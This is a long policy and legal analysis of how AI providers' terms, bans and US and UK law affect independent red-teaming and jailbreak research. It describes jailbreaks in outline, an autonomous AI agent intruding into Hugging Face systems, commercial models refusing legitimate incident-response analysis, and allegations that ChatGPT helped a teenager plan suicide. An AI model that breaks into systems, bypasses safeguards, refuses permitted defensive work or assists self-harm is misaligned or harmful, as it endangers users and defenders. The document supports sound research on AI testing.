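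A provider can look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check or confirmation from the organization under test. A record of reporting flaws is less reliable than it might seem. One extortionist in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed that two of the companies it was extorting had paid it $2,000 and $5,000 through bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. If the claim was true, the attacker had reported real flaws and received real payments, and could have shown both as proof of good faith.

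## Effects on independent safety research

Honest researchers may be unable to prove their good faith to a provider that has closed their account. In March 2024, 23 authors, including people who had tested AI models themselves, published a comparison of how companies treated such testing.

### The 2024 audit

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined seven developers and their main systems: OpenAI (GPT-4), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude 2), Meta (Llama 2), Inflection (Inflection-1), Cohere (Command) and the image generator Midjourney. It used eight criteria. Five were whether the company offered a public API, access to more than the model's final outputs, an access program for researchers, a bug bounty for security flaws and a legal safe harbor. The other three were whether it explained how it enforced its usage policy, gave users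 reasons for its decisions and heard appeals.

None of the seven providers had a legal safe harbor that clearly covered safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta protected people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to accounts, but did not protect all the research their usage policies forbade, such as getting a model to produce hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its API if the tester reported harmful outputs immediately, but made no explicit legal promise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained their enforcement in much detail, and the auditors found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

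Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while they were doing public-interest work. Midjourney suspended researchers most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't count the suspensions or check whether testing caused them.

The one case they describe involves Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23 authors. He and the AI critic Gary Marcus found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so such suspensions can quickly cost a tester hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. In its terms, Midjourney warned people who knowingly infringed copyright at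 its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A tester who generates a famous film character to show that the model copies it might well worry about this threat.

After reading a draft of the audit, OpenAI extended its safe harbor in late January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the auditors still found the scope ambiguous. But a copy of OpenAI's usage policy saved on October 3, 2025 already contains the ban on "unsolicited safety testing".

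The concession and the ban are formally compatible, since OpenAI could promise not to sue an academic and still block her access. She could also argue that a safe harbor for academic research meant her tests were solicited. Still, about twenty months after OpenAI singled out safety research for protection, it was explicitly prohibiting safety testing, and a cautious researcher would probably take that as a warning.

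### The seven companies by late 2026

Two later studies cover some of the same topics. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025, and concluded that these terms would prohibit research on breaching a model's guardrails. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Neither study examined Inflection or Cohere, so it is unclear whether Cohere's permission still stands. The policy tracker ConductAtlas quotes Midjourney terms that forbid automated tools, which would make it hard to run hundreds of test prompts.

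| Company | Position in the 2024 audit | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug bounty, appeals, safe harbor widened to academic safety research | Bans unsolicited safety testing, may make exceptions for specific partners, hears appeals |
| Google | Bug bounty, no safe harbor | Accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its AI reward program, may make exceptions to its usage policy |
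| Anthropic | No bug bounty or appeals, safe harbor for security research at its sole discretion | Takes reports through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, hears appeals, publishes ban counts, requires authorization for jailbreaking |
| Meta | Downloadable model, bug bounty, safe harbor at its sole discretion | Bans circumventing safety measures in Llama 4, with no exception in the clause |
| Midjourney | Appeals, but no bug bounty or safe harbor | Bans automated tools and reverse engineering |
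| Inflection | Appeals, but no bug bounty or safe harbor | Unclear |
| Cohere | Allowed attacks if the tester reported harmful outputs | Unclear |

The clearest improvements are in how companies handle reports and complaints, especially at Anthropic. Permission to test has changed much less. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The brief is weak evidence of what had changed by 2025, because all six of its authors had worked on the audit and it relied on the same review of seven companies.

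OpenAI now also tells developers that if its classifiers repeatedly rate an organization's requests to GPT-5 as high-risk, the organization will get an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it will lose access to the model. The email gives a lab some time to stop. But the whole organization loses access, so one student's red-teaming could leave everyone in the lab without a model they use for other work.

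### Topics avoided and findings withheld

Most of the evidence that researchers limit their own testing comes from the researchers themselves. Drawing on informal discussions among themselves and with others in the field, Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers may choose mild prompt attacks over dangerous ones, or test text when images would be more offensive. They also reported that many start only after someone else has tested a system, and then go no further than that person did.

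The auditors acknowledged that their sample left out people who had given up such research or never had access, which could make the effect look smaller than it is. But they were campaigning for safe harbors and may have paid more attention to colleagues who had run into trouble than to those who had tested for years without trouble.

The terms can affect research on topics other than jailbreaking. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI bans using personal traits or profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime, which could prevent research on online warning signs of terrorism. Anthropic's restrictions on inferring emotions could affect studies of loneliness or political opinion, and its rules on deception create uncertainty for psychologists, who often mislead participants about the purpose of an experiment. Davidson and colleagues worked from the documents alone,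 so they identified topics that researchers might avoid but did not measure whether anyone had avoided them. They suggested interviewing affected researchers next.

Researchers may also finish a test and keep the result quiet. According to the audit, some share findings only with close contacts or delay publishing the most sensitive ones because they don't know what a company will accept. *FLARE-AI* consulted 49 experts in mid-2025 and found another possible reason: many people who study AI flaws did not know about the existing reporting routes, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports, and of those three, only Anthropic's was run by an AI developer.

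*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Jailbreaking was in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection. A researcher may keep a jailbreak to herself because she fears a ban, doesn't know where to send the report, or expects the company to reject it. A safe harbor would mainly reduce the fear of a ban.

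Studies of social media have better data on how platform rules affect researchers. Zelin, in *Highly nuanced policy is very difficult to apply at scale*, surveyed people who study extremist material online and found that takedowns of accounts or content had affected up to 60% of them. The audit cites a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. These figures show that the fear can be widespread and well founded, but they do not apply directly to AI. Extremism researchers may store and share the material that platforms try to remove, whereas a chatbot tester's conversations are private.

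No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI testers how often the risk of a ban made them drop a test. *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025*, a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, covers a broader field than AI testing. According to an opinion piece in TechBullion, 85% of researchers named lack of funding as their main challenge. If AI testers are similar, some of the missing research was never done because it lacked funding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the "suppressive effects" of companies' terms, but it relies on earlier work and contains no new measurements.

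To see whether OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing discouraged research, one could count published tests of its models before and after the ban and compare the trend with that for models whose terms stayed the same. A relative fall would suggest that the ban did discourage research, unless researchers had lost interest in OpenAI's models for some other reason.

### Who gets to test

Researchers who don't want to break the terms can ask for permission, but the company then decides who tests its models. The auditors reported that applicants to researcher access programs often heard nothing back, and described a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees improved an applicant's chances. Testing that impression would require figures on applications and rejections.

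The companies' own texts confirm how much control they have over exceptions. When OpenAI grants one, it considers the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and the exception covers only the partner, use and conditions OpenAI approved. A researcher who finds something unexpected may therefore need to ask again before following it up. A company could also favor applicants whose questions are unlikely to embarrass it, without openly rejecting critics.

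Researchers outside the well-known institutions seem to have the most to fear. In an October 2024 talk about the audit, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre contrasted researchers who had connections to the elite labs with "less elite folks", who worried about losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies they tested. This testimony is secondhand but plausible, because people without a contact at the company may not know whom to email about a closed account.

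It is hard to hear from outsiders even when one tries. The 14 academic researchers consulted for *FLARE-AI* came from six American universities: MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, Northeastern and Harvard. Yet outsiders can find things specialists miss. Southen, an artist, may have been quicker than a computer scientist to recognize images that Midjourney had copied.

### The move to open-weight models

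Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that most of this research used OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama, and that Llama was popular partly because nobody could close a researcher's account for testing it. They gave no count of studies.

Researchers also have scientific reasons to prefer a model they can download. Rigorous testing often requires access to the model's internal workings and a version that does not change between experiments. With a commercial chatbot, it can be hard to tell whether the model declined a request or a separate filter blocked it. Some research on Llama would therefore have used Llama even if every provider had promised never to ban testers. Moving to open-weight models still has a drawback, because the auditors said researchers would rather test deployed systems with millions of users, where flaws pose immediate risks.

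A better-documented switch took place in July 2026, though it was prompted by refusals rather than the threat of a ban. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's response team first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Clearer usage policies would have helped Hugging Face only if the providers had also adjusted their filters.

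### The case for the providers

Providers' main difficulty is that testers and attackers send similar requests. To find out whether a chatbot will write a phishing email, a tester has to ask for one. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 claimed to be testing defenses, as a real security firm would. Even knowing a user's true occupation may not tell a provider whether to allow the request. In September 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off people whom the headline calls researchers.

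People who learn of a flaw can also exploit it. In 2026, after an outside report described a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the technique had unlocked only routine defensive security work. Anyone who knew of the technique before the classifier existed could have tried it, and the 99% figure doesn't cover variations that a reader of the report might devise.

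A blanket exemption for research would make both problems worse, because misusers would claim it too, and the provider would have to let each of them continue until it could disprove the claim.

### Conditions, registration and disclosure periods

Supporters of safe harbors would protect researchers only if they tested systems that were in scope, respected other people's privacy, harmed nobody and reported flaws promptly. Someone would judge this afterwards from the researcher's actions, so a fraudster who sent the phishing email to real victims would lose the protection. The auditors argue that a safe harbor with these conditions would not make misuse easier. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the auditors' summary of their proposal, had earlier proposed similar protection for research on social media.

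This seems right for harms that a provider can discover and stop in time. A provider that promised not to close accounts could still use its filters to block dangerous answers while it investigated. But a judgment made afterwards can't undo a serious attack, and it deters only people who have something to lose. Longpre described the conditions as verifiable, but a provider usually can't detect a secret sale of the jailbreak.

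The auditors suggest that researchers register before testing, using a form that lists their affiliation, API key, timeline and sensitive topics. Staff could then check a flagged account against the form and contact the researcher's supervisor if something looks wrong.

Suppose a provider flags 20 researchers and 40 fraudsters, and all of them claim to be doing research. Without registration, one claim in three is true. Now suppose 15 of the researchers had registered through a university, along with one fraudster who used a stolen identity. About 94% of the registered accounts belong to researchers, so the provider can safely be lenient with them. But only five of the 44 unregistered users are researchers, so an unregistered claim is true only about 11% of the time.

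Registration would help researchers with institutional backing and make other researchers look more suspicious. In the auditors' sketch, the company may suspend a flagged account that is unregistered, and one criterion for sparing an account is affiliation with a recognized institution. An independent artist like Southen might not have qualified unless an organization vouched for him.

A disclosure period, usually 90 days, addresses the problem of copying by giving the company time to fix a flaw before the researcher publishes it. It works best when one company can fix the flaw alone. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models may require five reports on different forms, and it is not safe to publish until the last company has fixed the flaw. Longpre had also heard from academics who wanted to post their findings on Twitter before a competitor did, and a 90-day wait makes it more likely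 that someone else will publish first.

The providers have a strong argument against protecting anyone who claims to be a researcher. Their argument against conditional protection is much weaker, except where the possible harm is so great that nobody should test without permission. Between these extremes, whether protection is justified depends on how many misusers would pass as researchers. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the auditors called for more empirical work on the trade-off.

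### When quiet tolerance suits researchers better

Formal rules could leave some researchers worse off. The auditors described OpenAI's enforcement in 2024 as "often lax", so a researcher who took the risk could usually test ChatGPT immediately, choose her own questions and publish when she liked. Under formal rules, she might have to wait for permission, accept written terms and delay her paper. A hobbyist would have to give up his anonymity and might still not qualify.

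A formal application process may also end the tolerance for people who don't use it. A reviewer has some reason to excuse a harmless jailbreak when the tester had no way to apply for permission, but may be less willing to do so if the tester could have applied and didn't. A provider could avoid this by protecting those who apply and treating everyone else as before, but it could hardly promise to keep overlooking violations without creating another formal rule.

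Tolerance is most useful to people with little to lose, such as someone running a short test on a spare account. It is much less useful to a doctoral student whose three-year project depends on access to one model, or to a lab that could lose access to GPT-5 because of one member's tests. A university lawyer is also unlikely to approve a project on the grounds that the company usually doesn't enforce its rules.

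A researcher can rely least on a provider's tolerance when she publishes under her own name a paper criticizing that provider, because the conversations she quotes as evidence are also evidence that she broke the terms.

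## What a tester who breaks the terms risks in law

The conversations a researcher quotes in her paper could also support a lawsuit or, in the worst case, a prosecution. Suppose a doctoral student in California signs up for a chatbot in her own name and sends it 90 prompts to test whether it will write phishing emails. Twelve of the prompts get past the safeguards. She never sends the emails, reports the flaw to the company, and publishes a paper three months later.

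### Breach of contract

The student had to accept the terms to open her account, so she probably can't deny that she entered a contract. A tester who used Microsoft's Copilot without logging in would have a better argument, because American courts often won't hold people to online terms they had no clear notice of.

The most likely penalty is losing the account, and a company with terms as broad as SpaceXSI's can impose it without proving a breach.

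To get money from her, the company would have to sue and prove a loss. Courts generally award enough to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept the contract. Her 90 prompts used little computing, and a staff member may have spent an hour reading them. The company could claim much more if criminals copied the jailbreak from her paper, but it would have to show that they learned it from her and that she could have foreseen the loss when she signed up. Organizations may also have to cover a provider's costs if a third party sues over their use of the service, as OpenAI's 2024 terms of use required.

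*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) found that model developers had suspended some accounts to enforce such terms, but none had sought money or a court order. It also argued that courts would probably not enforce many of them. The student's risk of paying damages therefore seems low. But each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so winning the case could cost her far more than the damages she would owe if she lost. A threatening letter from a large company may be enough to make her withdraw the paper.

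### Whether past tolerance is a defense

If the company did sue, the student might point out that it had let thousands of other people jailbreak the chatbot. This alone would not help her much, because a company can forgive one person's breach without forgiving everyone's. She would need to show that it had given up its rights against her, which she could argue in two ways under contract law.

The first is waiver, which means knowingly giving up a right. Under California law, which governs many AI companies' terms, she would need clear evidence that the company knew the facts and chose not to insist on the rule. She cannot show this if nobody detected the violation, or if it was flagged but nobody opened the flag. Tolerance in the strict sense comes closer to waiver because it requires knowledge, but a company may decide not to act today while intending to keep its right to act later.

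The other argument is estoppel, which stops a party from enforcing a right after its own conduct has led someone else to rely on the right not being enforced. The programmers who used Claude through OpenCode could have tried this argument if Anthropic had known about the practice and let them believe it was acceptable. The student would find it harder to make, because the provider's silence about other people's jailbreaks gave her little reason to believe that hers were welcome.

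Providers also protect themselves with no-waiver clauses. Under OpenAI's 2024 terms, failing to enforce a provision did not waive the right to enforce it later. Courts usually respect such clauses, but a company can waive the clause itself through its conduct. If a member of the safety team thanked the student for her report and asked for more examples, the student would have a good defense for the tests she ran afterwards. She might even argue that she had permission.

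The closest precedent is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, which ended in 2022. hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn's terms forbade automated collection, but its employees had attended hiQ's conferences for a couple of years before LinkedIn told hiQ to stop in 2017. A federal trial court held that hiQ had breached the terms but left its waiver and estoppel defenses for trial. The companies settled before trial, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. The case suggests that years of visible tolerance can make a defense plausible, but hiQ had much better evidence of LinkedIn's knowledge than most AI testers could get.

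A successful defense might excuse the student's past tests, but the company could still end any waiver by giving notice. It could also still close her account, if the terms let it do so at its discretion. The main danger for testers is a ban, and waiver and estoppel therefore do little to protect them. They are mostly defenses against paying damages, which companies rarely seek from testers.

### When breaking the terms becomes computer crime

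The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorized access. The lowest tier of criminal penalty for obtaining information this way is up to a year in prison, and victims can also sue. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) counts close to a dozen separate grounds of liability and notes that the law has no exemption for research.

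Whoever controls the computer grants this authorization, so the worry is that a usage policy could define the crime. For years many courts came close to accepting this, reasoning that a person who did something a website's terms forbade had exceeded the access those terms allowed. The *Mirage* article describes the result as "a sort of super-charged civil tort claim" for breaking terms of service. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that merely testing a system in ways its terms forbade might violate the CFAA, and that the risk varied by region because the federal appeals courts disagreed.

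The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. They feared prosecution, so they sued the government before they started. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), an audit of YouTube's recommendations, cited the ruling in discussing whether its own methods were lawful. However, a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

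The Supreme Court went further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a license-plate database. His department forbade this, but his login gave him access. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer, such as files or databases, that are off limits to them, and that Van Buren had not done so. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so a person who is allowed in does not commit this crime by entering for a forbidden purpose.

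The Court left open what counts as a closed gate. It may take a technical barrier, such as a password, or a contract term that puts part of the system off limits may be enough. In *hiQ*, an appeals court then found it doubtful that the CFAA applies to pages anyone can read without logging in. That helps people who collect public data more than it helps chatbot testers, who usually need an account. Although hiQ did well on the CFAA question, it still lost on the contract claim.

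### Applying the cases to a prompt

The student had a valid account and used it to send prompts and receive answers, which is what the account is for. When the model writes a phishing email at her request, she isn't opening a file that was closed to her. On this view, she misused access she had, as Van Buren did. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier* quotes Park and Albert (2024), who advise researchers that they do not violate the CFAA if they hold valid credentials for everything they access. The *Mirage* article likewise concludes that only "hacking to obtain access you don't have" triggers the law.

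A prosecutor could reply that the safeguard is itself a gate, because it is a technical barrier that the company put there to keep users away from certain outputs, and the student deliberately got around it. Albert, Penney and Kumar examined the problem in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024). *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier*, citing their work, calls the law's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question".

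The student's side seems stronger, because a safeguard of this kind controls what the model writes, and Van Buren's case was about which parts of a computer a person may enter. But a different type of test could easily change the answer. If she got the chatbot to reveal another customer's files, she would have reached stored information that was never open to her. If she planted instructions that made someone else's AI assistant open that person's mailbox, she would have entered the mailbox without its owner's permission, and even the chatbot company's permission might not have protected her. The CFAA also has a provision on damaging computers, which could cover a test that crashed the service for other users.

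A ban also changes a tester's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. The court also said that breaking the terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. A tester who loses her account and opens another under a different name may therefore take a greater legal risk than she did with the original jailbreak, because the company has now told her personally that she may not use its service.

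To sue under the CFAA, a company usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, but it can include the cost of investigating. Fifty hours of staff time at $100 an hour would be enough. Microsoft brought such a claim in December 2024 against people it accused of using stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service and produce harmful images. Using stolen credentials is much more clearly unauthorized access than anything the student did.

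### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* limits the protection to people who access a computer only to look for, examine or fix a security flaw. They must also try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The department said it would also decline most cases based only on exceeding a contract's limits, as Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains.

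The student seems to meet these conditions, if a jailbreak counts as a security flaw. It probably does when a criminal could use it to write phishing emails. Someone who jailbreaks a model to show that it gives racist answers has a weaker case, because the harm comes from what the model writes and no computer becomes less secure. A tester who finds racist answers by asking ordinary questions is even further from security research, but she hardly needs the protection because she has bypassed nothing. The policy's wording therefore leaves testers most exposed when they get around a safeguard to study bias, hate speech or another problem that isn't about security.

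The policy also has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, so researchers cannot treat it as a concrete assurance against liability, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. Nor does it bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws.

The promise resembles AI providers' tolerance, because the law still covers conduct that the authorities choose not to punish. It is more useful than silent tolerance, though, because the department published its conditions in advance. Wu proposed much the same for copyright owners with his "no action policy". But Justice Department policies generally give defendants no right they can enforce in court, and the department can change them without Congress. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, so a test that one administration would have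 ignored could still be prosecuted under the next. The student also has to trust a prosecutor to agree that she acted in good faith.

### Copyright law and the failed exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had in mind measures such as the encryption on a film disc. Testers began to worry that the section also covered jailbreaking, because an AI model runs on software, which copyright can protect, and a usage policy may use the same verb, "circumvent". A company that won such a case could choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if it had lost nothing. If the student's twelve successful prompts all counted, she would owe between $2,400 and $30,000.

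A DMCA claim against her would probably fail. Her prompts changed what the model wrote but did not unlock its code, and the phishing emails are hardly works that the company was protecting from copying. The *Mirage* article calls such a claim against competitors weak, because AI companies would have to make a doubtful assertion about their models that they would not want to make. But Microsoft included a DMCA claim in its 2024 lawsuit, so testers cannot assume that no company will try.

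Every three years, the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already have one. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for another that would let researchers get around access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias and share their findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). By the time the Office decided, supporters wanted the exemption to cover broader "trustworthiness" research, including research on sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs.

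The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) restated in its final rule that it recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence favors it. Supporters had to show that section 1201 was harming research, or was likely to. In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that supports security research, cited an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals described a fear of legal risk. The Council argued that the Office had never before required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof. Opponents replied that the supporters had not met their burden, which included showing that the research itself would not infringe copyright.

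The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Copyright Office must consult on exemptions, sided with the researchers and supported enabling AI trustworthiness research. But Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress denied it. Her main reason, quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, was that the harms "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. She considered the research important but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with the issue.

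In rejecting the petition, the Copyright Office indicated that common techniques for testing AI do not by themselves violate section 1201, so many researchers may never have needed the exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the decision for that reason. The Office's interpretation doesn't bind the courts, but a researcher sued by a company could cite it.

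Perlmutter also seems right about the main source of the chilling effect. A company can close a researcher's account without relying on section 1201, and an exemption would not have made it reopen the account. Still, the open letter was evidence that people feared lawsuits as well as bans. A researcher deciding whether to publish may not know how weak the claim against her would be, and an exemption would have spared her having to ask a lawyer.

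In October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would consider ten classes of new, expanded or disputed exemptions in the next round (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The summary does not list the classes, so AI research may or may not be among them. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents had challenged. Security researchers should therefore keep theirs, and the renewed exemptions would last from October 2027 to October 2030.

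### When the output itself is a crime

The provider's permission would have removed most of the student's legal risk described so far. If the provider had invited her tests, she would not have broken a contract, gained unauthorized access, or circumvented anything without its consent. But no provider can authorize a tester to produce material that is illegal to possess.

The clearest example is child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law makes it illegal to red-team AI models with such material, "even simulated", and that this makes it harder for the company to check its own safeguards. The law restricts OpenAI's staff as well as outsiders. A tester who asked an image generator for such material to see whether it would refuse would commit a crime if it complied and she kept the result.

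A researcher testing whether a model will generate child sexual abuse material could not count on the provider's tolerance. OpenAI bans users who try to generate or upload such material and reports them to the US clearinghouse for these cases. She might eventually persuade an investigator that she was testing a safeguard, but by then she would have lost her account and been named in a child abuse report.

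Some American states have begun to address the legal risk to testers. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing child sexual abuse material, but the exemption does not protect testers from stricter federal laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. In that article, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn says red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while criminals face no such limit, and she calls on Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor so that companies can test their models without fear of prosecution.

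OpenAI has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says gives clear legal protection to responsible efforts to detect and reduce AI-generated abuse material. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asked states more generally for a "good-faith CSAM [child sexual abuse material] prevention safe harbor". State laws of this kind would leave the same federal gap as Arkansas's law. Depending on whom they cover, they might also protect companies but not independent researchers.

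Britain has gone further, though the protection was incomplete in late 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images online, could not test AI products thoroughly without risking an offense if a tool produced an illegal image. In November 2025, the foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) described this problem, and the government announced a new defense for authorized testers. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the foundation as testers.

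Parliament put the idea into sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on June 29, 2026. These sections let a minister create the defense by regulation and then authorize people to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The minister may attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorization, and the regulations may make it a crime to break a condition.

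The sections do not protect anyone until the minister makes regulations and authorizes a tester, and no regulations appear to have followed by early December 2026. A British researcher who assumed the new law already covered her could commit a serious offense. The act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make or possess AI tools designed to produce child abuse images. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), ministers could use the testing defense to let suitable organizations possess such tools to study them.

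The defense could cover more than child abuse images. The list of offenses includes extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults, so an authorized tester might also check whether a chatbot will alter a photograph of a colleague to make them appear undressed. The list does not include offenses under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main hacking law, and the sections do not override a provider's terms. A charity with a minister's authorization could therefore still lose its account for doing the authorized tests.

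This system resembles verified access more than a safe harbor, because the state decides in advance who may test. That seems reasonable for material this harmful, though researchers without an organization behind them may never qualify.

### Reform of Britain's hacking law

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime, and security researchers there have long wanted a more general defense to that charge. British courts do not have to follow *Van Buren*. Authorization depends on the consent of whoever is entitled to control access, so a prosecutor might argue that a usage policy that banned safety testing withheld that consent. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument against a user with a valid account.

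In December 2025, a British minister announced that the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards, Computer Weekly reported. On February 23, 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that a review of the act was still going on, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

The next day, a committee debated two attempts to speed it up (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). Both would have required only a review, so neither would have protected anyone directly. The review under new clause 18 would have covered whether the act helps or harms the security of the networks that a new cybersecurity bill regulates. The opposition's new clause 19 would have required the government to review the need for a research defense within twelve months of the bill becoming law.

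By May 2026, the government had a proposal, but Jen Ellis, who advises it on cyber policy, told The Record that the plan was "much narrower" than the legal safe harbor researchers had hoped for to protect good-faith security research. Even a broader defense for people who "spot and share vulnerabilities" might not help most AI testers, because a biased or hateful answer may not count as a vulnerability. The Justice Department's policy raises the same difficulty.

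### One tester's risks

The next table is again about the student in California. In the row on abuse material, we assume that she also tested an image generator, and in the last row, we assume that she did her work in Britain.

| Law | What she risks | Her protection in December 2026 | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Losing her account is likely, paying damages unlikely | Little against a ban; against damages, the company's need to prove a loss and perhaps waiver or estoppel | Publishing a jailbreak that criminals then use |
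| CFAA, criminal charge | Up to a year in prison for the basic offense, but a charge is very unlikely | *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's 2022 policy | Reaching other people's data |
| CFAA, civil claim | Damages or a court order, both unlikely | *Van Buren* and the $5,000 threshold | Returning under a new name after a ban |
| DMCA section 1201 | $2,400 to $30,000 if all twelve jailbreaks counted, but a claim would probably fail | The Copyright Office's 2024 interpretation, but no exemption for AI research | Breaking a password or encryption to reach the model's code |
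| Laws on child sexual abuse material | Prosecution, a ban and a report to the clearinghouse | None under federal law | Keeping or sharing any image |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Prosecution for unauthorized access, probably unlikely with a valid account | No research defense yet | Testing after the company has told her to stop |

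## How unenforced terms affect the provider's own liability

The clause that puts a tester at legal risk can also protect the provider when someone sues it. A company that has ignored thousands of violations can still cite the rule in court. It usually does so to show that the user caused the harm by using the product in a forbidden way, not to make the user pay, so it matters little how often the company punished other people for the same thing.

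This defense works best against people who accepted the terms. Someone who loses his savings to a phishing email written by a chatbot may never have used the chatbot. The provider can't hold him to its terms, though it can still blame the criminal who broke them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. He had started using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents allege that ChatGPT came to help him plan his death, and that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent his messages to human reviewers. They say in their complaint that OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 messages for self-harm. *Raine v. OpenAI*, an analysis by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, calls this unused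 ability to intervene perhaps the most startling allegation in the case.

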